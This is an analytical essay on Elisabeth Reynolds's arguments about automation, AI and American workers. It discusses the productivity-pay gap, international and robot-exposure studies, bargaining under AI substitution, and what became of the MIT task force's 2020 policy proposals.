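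When Representative Jan Schakowsky asked whether AI would make ordinary workers' jobs disappear, Reynolds said that technology had increased inequality and hollowed out middle-class jobs "because it replaces workers". She argued that AI could have a different effect if employers used it to guide people with less education through tasks they could not yet do alone, but she did not predict that employers would use it this way.

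Another witness, Jason Oxman, who heads a technology trade association, unintentionally showed how much depends on that choice. He said AI and other automation had raised output per employee by 120 percent at an Ericsson factory in Texas, and that such tools do not replace humans. After a gain of that size, a factory needs only about 45 workers to make what 100 made before, so it has work for all 100 only if it sells 2.2 times as much.

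Reynolds also told the subcommittee that "a lights-out factory", one that runs without workers, "really can't innovate". She had seen some of the evidence for this in her own research on large manufacturers, *Factories of the Future* (Helper, Reynolds and colleagues, 2021). The final report describes a case from Helper's research in which a new machine vision system suddenly reported far more defects. Experienced workers realized that many were false alarms and helped engineers move the system to a better position. But managers of large firms in Berger's study were evenly split between those who wanted a factory with as few people as possible and those who said their best ideas came from the shop floor. A firm that cares more about labor costs than new ideas may still choose to run a factory without workers.

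Her later remarks on adoption were more optimistic. In a podcast for Tulip, the factory software company she advises, she said that AI in manufacturing might have been hype a year or two earlier but "now it feels like everybody's on board". She formed that impression over a season of industry conferences, which small firms that have not bought anything are less likely to attend.

### When slow adoption helps workers

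Reynolds had told chief information officers that slow change gave people a chance to adjust. In Congress, she treated slow adoption as a weakness that the government should correct. She had not reversed her position, since the 2020 report she co-wrote already recommended helping small manufacturers buy advanced machinery. But the two arguments are in tension, because people would have less time to adjust if her policies worked.

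Slow adoption is more likely to protect workers whose employer has no faster competitors. A warehouse has to be reasonably near its customers, and a truck making deliveries in Ohio has to drive on Ohio's roads. Foreign firms cannot easily take that work, so a delay in automating it gives workers more time. A factory making metal parts can lose its work to foreign firms. American manufacturing lost 5 million jobs between 2000 and 2016, and Berger and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to cheap imports, not to rising productivity. Mehta and Levy point out that plant closures are often sudden and concentrated in particular towns, while automation in logistics is slower and affects jobs scattered across the country.

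Small manufacturers have also fallen further behind large ones. In the early 1970s, plants with more than 500 workers shipped about 22 percent more per employee than smaller plants. By 2012, the difference was 96 percent, according to a calculation by Ben Armstrong that Berger and colleagues cite. Reynolds's case for faster adoption is strong for small manufacturers, because a supplier that stays far less productive than its rivals cannot protect its workers for long.

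Faster adoption would still have drawbacks. Machinists in Berger's study kept their jobs partly because their employers kept the old machines, and a subsidy for replacing equipment would weaken that protection. Higher productivity would not necessarily raise pay either, as the task force had concluded about the previous forty years. Reynolds was suitably cautious when she told Congress that productivity "can also lead to increasing wages". But she proposed nothing on unions or the minimum wage in her opening statement, although the 2020 report had treated both as central to who gains.

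She also cited an estimate that manufacturers could be short of nearly 2 million workers by 2033, and noted that their ordinary workers earn less than the average across all industries. The low pay may partly explain the projected shortage. Berger's team doubted that the firms complaining of shortages before the pandemic really lacked workers, rather than people willing to work long shifts for little more than the minimum wage. One company raised pay and improved training, and its annual turnover fell from 50 percent to 10 percent. Another Ohio employer admitted to "milking the recession" by keeping wages low for years after the financial crisis, and raised them when Amazon came to town offering $15 an hour.

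## Comparing countries: how far institutions decide who gains

Reynolds's claim about who gains depends mostly on a comparison with other rich countries, where ordinary workers did better despite similar technology and trade. Autor and colleagues begin with the gap between productivity and pay in the United States.

### The gap between productivity and pay

From 1948 to 1978, American output per hour rose by 108 percent, and the pay of production workers rose by 95 percent. From 1978 to 2016, output per hour rose by another 66 percent, but median pay rose by only 9 percent. The difference between the two growth rates is the productivity-pay gap. Take a worker who earned $20 an hour in 1978, with all amounts in constant prices. By 2016, her pay would have been:

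if it had tracked productivity: $20 × 1.66 = $33.20

at the median's actual growth: $20 × 1.09 = $21.80

Over a 2,000-hour year, the difference comes to $22,800.

Economists dispute how much of this gap is real. It has three parts:

productivity ÷ median pay = (1 ÷ labor's share of income) × (consumer prices ÷ output prices) × (average pay ÷ median pay)

The middle term appears because statisticians adjust pay for the prices of what people buy, but adjust output for the prices of everything the economy produces. If consumer prices rise faster, a gap opens between pay and productivity even if workers' share of income stays the same. Autor and colleagues accept that the typical worker's purchasing power has probably grown faster than measured, but think the same is true of productivity. Most of the gap comes from the last term. Average pay roughly kept up with productivity until the early 2000s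 because the pay of highly educated workers rose steeply, and labor's share of income fell only later.

The median worker became much better educated between 1979 and 2018. The share of workers with mid-range wages who had a four-year degree rose from 20 to 35 percent among men and from 13 to 45 percent among women. This suggests that the median worker may also have become much more productive, though nobody can test this directly because the data measure the output of industries, not individuals.

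The international figures come from the OECD and cover 24 countries between 1995 and 2013. American productivity grew by 1.8 percent a year and median pay by 0.5 percent, a gap of 1.3 percentage points. The gap was 0.7 points in Canada, Australia, Japan and the Netherlands, and 0.2 in Germany, Austria and Norway. In 2015, workers without a high school diploma earned $10.33 an hour in the United States, $14.01 in Canada and $18.18 in Germany, adjusted for the cost of living.

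Autor and colleagues then identify changes in American institutions. Collective bargaining coverage, the share of workers whose pay and conditions come from a union agreement, fell from 26 percent in 1979 to 12 percent in 2017. Among comparable countries, only Britain had such a large proportional fall, and inequality rose unusually fast there too. Congress also let inflation erode the federal minimum wage, which by 2020 was worth about 35 percent less than in 1979.

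Both have weakened since. Unions represented about 11 percent of American employees in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The federal minimum wage has stayed at $7.25 since 2009, while prices rose by roughly a quarter between 2020 and 2025. It is now worth little more than half of its 1979 value:

0.65 ÷ 1.24 ≈ 0.52

About 30 states have higher minimums, so many low-paid workers have lost less than this.

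Employers have also moved work outside the standard job. *How 35 percent of U.S. employees are left on the margins* (Dizikes, 2026) describes a 2026 book for which the task force member Paul Osterman surveyed more than 6,000 workers. Osterman estimates that 12 percent of American workers are on contract and 5 percent are freelancers or gig workers. Another 17 percent are what he calls marginal workers, ordinary employees whose employer does not intend to keep or promote them.

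### How much the comparison can prove

The 2020 report acknowledges that most of the other countries had a productivity-pay gap too, so shared technology is probably part of the cause. Subtracting another country's gap from the American gap of 1.3 points gives a rough estimate of how much is specific to the United States. If shared forces produced Canada's gap of 0.7 points, the American part is 0.6 points, or 46 percent. If Germany is the better baseline, it is 1.1 points, or 85 percent. Both are generous estimates of the effect of institutions, because they assume that institutions account for every difference between the countries.

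The comparison also cannot separate the effects of one institution from those of another. Germany had no national minimum wage until 2015, and Austria and Norway still have none. All three relied on collective agreements, so their small gaps are evidence for bargaining but almost no evidence about minimum wages. High pay can also be a cause of high productivity as well as a result, because when the law or a union raises pay, employers have to find ways to make workers worth the higher cost.

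Besides institutions, a shortage of workers can raise low pay, although the shortage may not last. *The Unexpected Compression* (Autor, Dube and McGrew, 2023) shows that pay rose fastest at the bottom after the pandemic, when employers competed hard for scarce workers. Low-paid workers regained some of the ground they had lost since 1980 without any revival of unions or a higher federal minimum wage.

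The 2020 report also argued that the United States gained little from its inequality, since its employment rates were middling and its economy had grown no faster than its peers' over the previous half-century. That argument is weaker now. The American economy has grown much faster than Germany's since 2019, and Germany's shrank in both 2023 and 2024. Expensive energy and weak exports explain some of this, so the gap doesn't by itself show that German labor law held back growth. But the claim that better treatment of workers came with "equally strong economic growth" should specify the period it covers.

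### Robots in the United States and Germany

Economists can test the effect of robots more directly by comparing places that were exposed to many robots with places that were not. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo did this for 722 local labor markets in *Robots and Jobs* (2020). They found that, nationally, one more robot per 1,000 workers cut the share of Americans in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. The local declines were larger, at 0.39 points and 0.77 percent, according to MIT Sloan. MIT News' *How many jobs do robots really replace?* explains that each robot replaced 6.6 jobs locally but 3.3 nationally because people elsewhere gained from cheaper goods.

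American firms added about one robot per 1,000 workers between 1993 and 2007, so the national effect on wages was around 0.4 percent. Robots can therefore explain very little of the shortfall in median pay, which by 2016 was 34 percent lower than it would have been if it had followed productivity since 1978.

Other kinds of automation may explain far more. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that 50 to 70 percent of the change in the American wage structure since 1980 came from falling relative pay among groups that did routine work in rapidly automating industries. This is the most serious evidence against treating institutions as the main explanation. It doesn't settle the question, because they compared groups of workers within the United States, and the same machines might have lowered pay less in countries with stronger unions.

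Germany is a good place to look for that, because it had many more robots. Figures from 2017 that Equitable Growth reproduced put it at 7.6 per 1,000 workers, against 1.6 in the United States. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, applied Acemoglu and Restrepo's method to 402 German regions between 1994 and 2014. Nobody had counted the robots in each region, so they predicted the number from local industries:

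predicted exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × robots added per 1,000 workers in that industry nationally)

If carmakers provide 20 percent of a region's jobs and added 100 robots per 1,000 workers nationally, they contribute 20 robots per 1,000 workers to the region's exposure. German demand for cars could drive both robot purchases and hiring, so the researchers used robot adoption in seven other European countries to isolate the effect of the robots.

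Each robot eliminated about 1.7 German manufacturing jobs, but new jobs in services made up for them, mostly in firms that serve other businesses. Robots had no detectable effect on total employment. But under the stricter of the two methods Dauth and colleagues used to calculate uncertainty, neither the loss in manufacturing nor the gain in services is clearly different from zero.

Workers in exposed regions became more likely to stay at their original plant, often in a better job. Dauth and colleagues suggest that firing costs made layoffs expensive and that higher productivity created other work to move people into. Young people bore most of the loss because factories hired fewer of them, much as the American insurer did when it automated office work. More of them went to college instead. Workers who had to leave their plant lost a good deal of income.

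The most useful result for Reynolds's argument is that German factory job losses occurred mainly in regions where unions were weaker. Comparing regions within one country avoids many of the problems of comparing whole countries, but regions with strong unions may also differ in other ways. Dauth and colleagues say only that the result "hints at" the importance of institutions.

German institutions seem to have protected jobs better than they protected labor's share of the gains. In *Adjusting to Robots* (2018), a presentation by the same economists, they reported that robots raised productivity while wages and labor's share of income fell. In their 2021 paper, the average effect on wages was indistinguishable from zero, but even that means workers kept their pay without getting a visible share of what the robots added. The offsetting service jobs came mainly from robots in the car industry,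 which exports much of what it makes. A country without such an industry might not get the same result from the same labor laws.

Susan Helper, an economist who has written with Reynolds, told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that Germany, Japan and South Korea have many robots alongside high manufacturing employment and wages (Helper, 2026). These countries show that robots need not ruin factory work, but the comparison doesn't establish why. South Korea is an awkward example for Reynolds because it has good factory wages in an economy that shares its gains badly. It was one of only two countries in the OECD comparison with a larger productivity-pay gap than the United States, and its workers without a high school diploma earned $6.30 an hour.

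Helper did not claim that the gains reach workers automatically. In 2024, a quarter of American production workers earned less than $18 an hour, the starting wage at Walmart. She also noted that English wages stagnated from about 1790 to 1840 while machines greatly increased output. She credits unions, public education and the vote for the later rise in wages. This history supports Reynolds's view that institutions help decide who gains, but it also shows that gains can come too slowly for many workers, since many in that period did not live fifty years.

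### If AI could replace most labor

Unions and minimum wages work because employers need workers. If AI could do most jobs, employers would need workers much less, and the institutions Reynolds wants to repair might stop working.

A simple model of bargaining shows why. Suppose a worker and an employer split whatever they gain by dealing with each other:

wage = fallback + bargaining share × (most the employer would pay − fallback)

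The fallback is what the worker could get elsewhere. Suppose it is $15 an hour, and the worker produces $50 an hour that the employer cannot get any other way. With a bargaining share of 0.5, the wage is $32.50. A strong union that raises the share to 0.8 brings it to $43. Now suppose AI can do the same work for $20 an hour. The employer will pay no more than that, so the wage is $17.50 without the union and $19 with it. The union's gain for the worker has fallen from $10.50 an hour to $1.50. A minimum wage above $20 would lead the employer to buy the AI instead.

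Restrepo models the extreme case in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), where computers can do all economically valuable work. In his model, wages settle at the cost of the computing power that would replace each worker, and labor's share of income shrinks toward zero. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh find that wages can keep rising if some tasks always remain too complex for machines. Otherwise, wages can collapse, possibly after a period of growth with little warning of the fall.

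Autor and colleagues recognized the worry that machines might become cheaper than people at a growing share of tasks. But they judged human-like AI to be far off, and expected rich countries to have more job openings than workers for the next two decades. Their view is less reassuring now that one system can do many kinds of office work, even though people still have to check the results.

A better reply is that some institutions do not depend on scarce labor. A government can tax profits and pay benefits whether or not employers need workers, and citizens can vote for this without going on strike. The 2020 report covers little of this. It left guaranteed income to a separate paper because the evidence was too preliminary, and its proposals mostly assume that people will keep earning their living from jobs.

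Governments could also try to influence what developers build. A paper from Brookings (2026) argues that companies invest too little in AI that extends workers' skills, partly because of a widespread belief in automation for its own sake. It considers nine policy directions, including tax reform and investment in health care and education. These might postpone the problem by keeping workers useful for longer, but they would not solve it if a machine could do the whole job more cheaply.

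The objection is therefore strong against relying permanently on unions and minimum wages, but much weaker against institutions in general. It is also a reason to act early, because workers can bargain for a share of future gains only while employers still need them. The hospitality union UNITE HERE did something like this in 2018, when it won up to six months' notice of new technology, the right to negotiate over it, and retraining and severance pay for anyone the technology displaced.

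### The proposed remedies and what became of them

The 2020 report addressed its proposals to the next administration. Since then, the federal government has adopted few of them and moved in the opposite direction on the main tax proposal.

Autor and colleagues wanted a federal minimum wage of at least 40 percent of the national median, rising with inflation. They cite research showing that well-chosen minimum wages reduce poverty and eliminate few or no jobs. After Germany introduced its minimum wage in 2015, inefficient firms shrank and efficient ones grew, which helped the workers who got a raise but hurt small employers. The U.S. median wage was about $23.80 an hour in 2024, so 40 percent would have been roughly $9.50, less than many states already required. In 2021, the Senate rejected an increase to $15, and Congress has not passed a smaller one.

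The report proposed stronger enforcement of the right to organize and new forms of worker representation. American law bars companies without a union from having works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees in German firms. About half of non-union workers told researchers they would join a union, up from a third in earlier decades. In 2021, the House passed a bill to make organizing easier, but the Senate did not pass it. For most of 2025, the board that enforces labor law had too few members to decide cases. In Brookings' *A people first vision for the future of work*, Helper and three co-authors warned in March 2026 of the "ongoing demise of regulatory institutions".

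Unemployment insurance lets people look for a suitable job instead of taking the first one available, but fewer than 30 percent of the unemployed received regular state benefits in the years before the pandemic. In five states, someone who worked 20 hours a week at the minimum wage for half a year earned too little to qualify. The report proposed counting hours instead of earnings. Congress covered gig workers and the self-employed during the pandemic, which showed this was possible, but let the program expire in September 2021.

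**Training.** Employers hesitate to pay for general skills because a trained worker can leave for a competitor, so the report recommended more public money for programs that work closely with employers. In a randomized trial of one of the best of these, Project QUEST in San Antonio, participants earned over $5,000 a year more than the control group by the ninth year. Most evaluations of similar programs found earnings gains of around 20 percent or more.

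The evidence is much weaker for middle-aged people who have lost a job, the group most likely to enter retraining because of automation. In one evaluation, about three-quarters found work, but they earned only 75 to 85 percent of their old pay. Federal funding under the main training law fell from $4.62 billion in 2001 to $2.82 billion in 2019. A bill to renew that law failed in December 2024, and the program for workers displaced by trade stopped admitting new groups in 2022. A 2025 tax law did make one change in line with the report, extending federal Pell Grants to job training courses as short as eight weeks, starting in July 2026.

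The report called for more public research, because private firms neglect work that may take decades to become profitable. The federal share of American research spending had fallen from about 40 percent in 1985 to 25 percent in 2015. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized large increases, but Congress has since provided much less than that.

The report also recommended ending accelerated depreciation, which lets firms deduct the cost of equipment faster than the equipment wears out. A firm that pays tax at 21 percent and deducts the full cost of a $100,000 machine at once saves $21,000 immediately. Spreading the deduction over ten years saves $2,100 a year, worth about $16,200 today at 5 percent interest. The faster deduction is worth about $4,800 more, which may be enough to persuade a firm that is undecided about buying the machine. Firms already deduct wages immediately, so defenders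 can say that the rule treats machines and workers alike, but employers also pay a 7.65 percent payroll tax on most wages that they don't pay on machines.

The 2025 tax law made the immediate deduction permanent. People who share Reynolds's aims disagree about this, because the deduction also helps small manufacturers modernize. Helper told Congress that general tax breaks for equipment "may be useful", but she opposed an extra one for robots and thought the money might do more good if spent on advice for small firms. The report's proposed tax credit for training workers, which would have offset some of the advantage to machines, has not become law.

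Recent federal policy on AI and jobs has been more cautious. In its AI Action Plan, the administration told the Labor Department to set up a hub to study AI's effects on the workforce, according to GovAI's *Understanding AI’s Labor Market Impacts*. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* (2026) favors targeted measures over sweeping intervention, with changes as the evidence develops. This approach suits uncertainty about which jobs AI will affect, but it is a weaker answer to the gap between productivity and pay that Reynolds and her co-authors described, because that gap opened four decades ago and affected most of the workforce.
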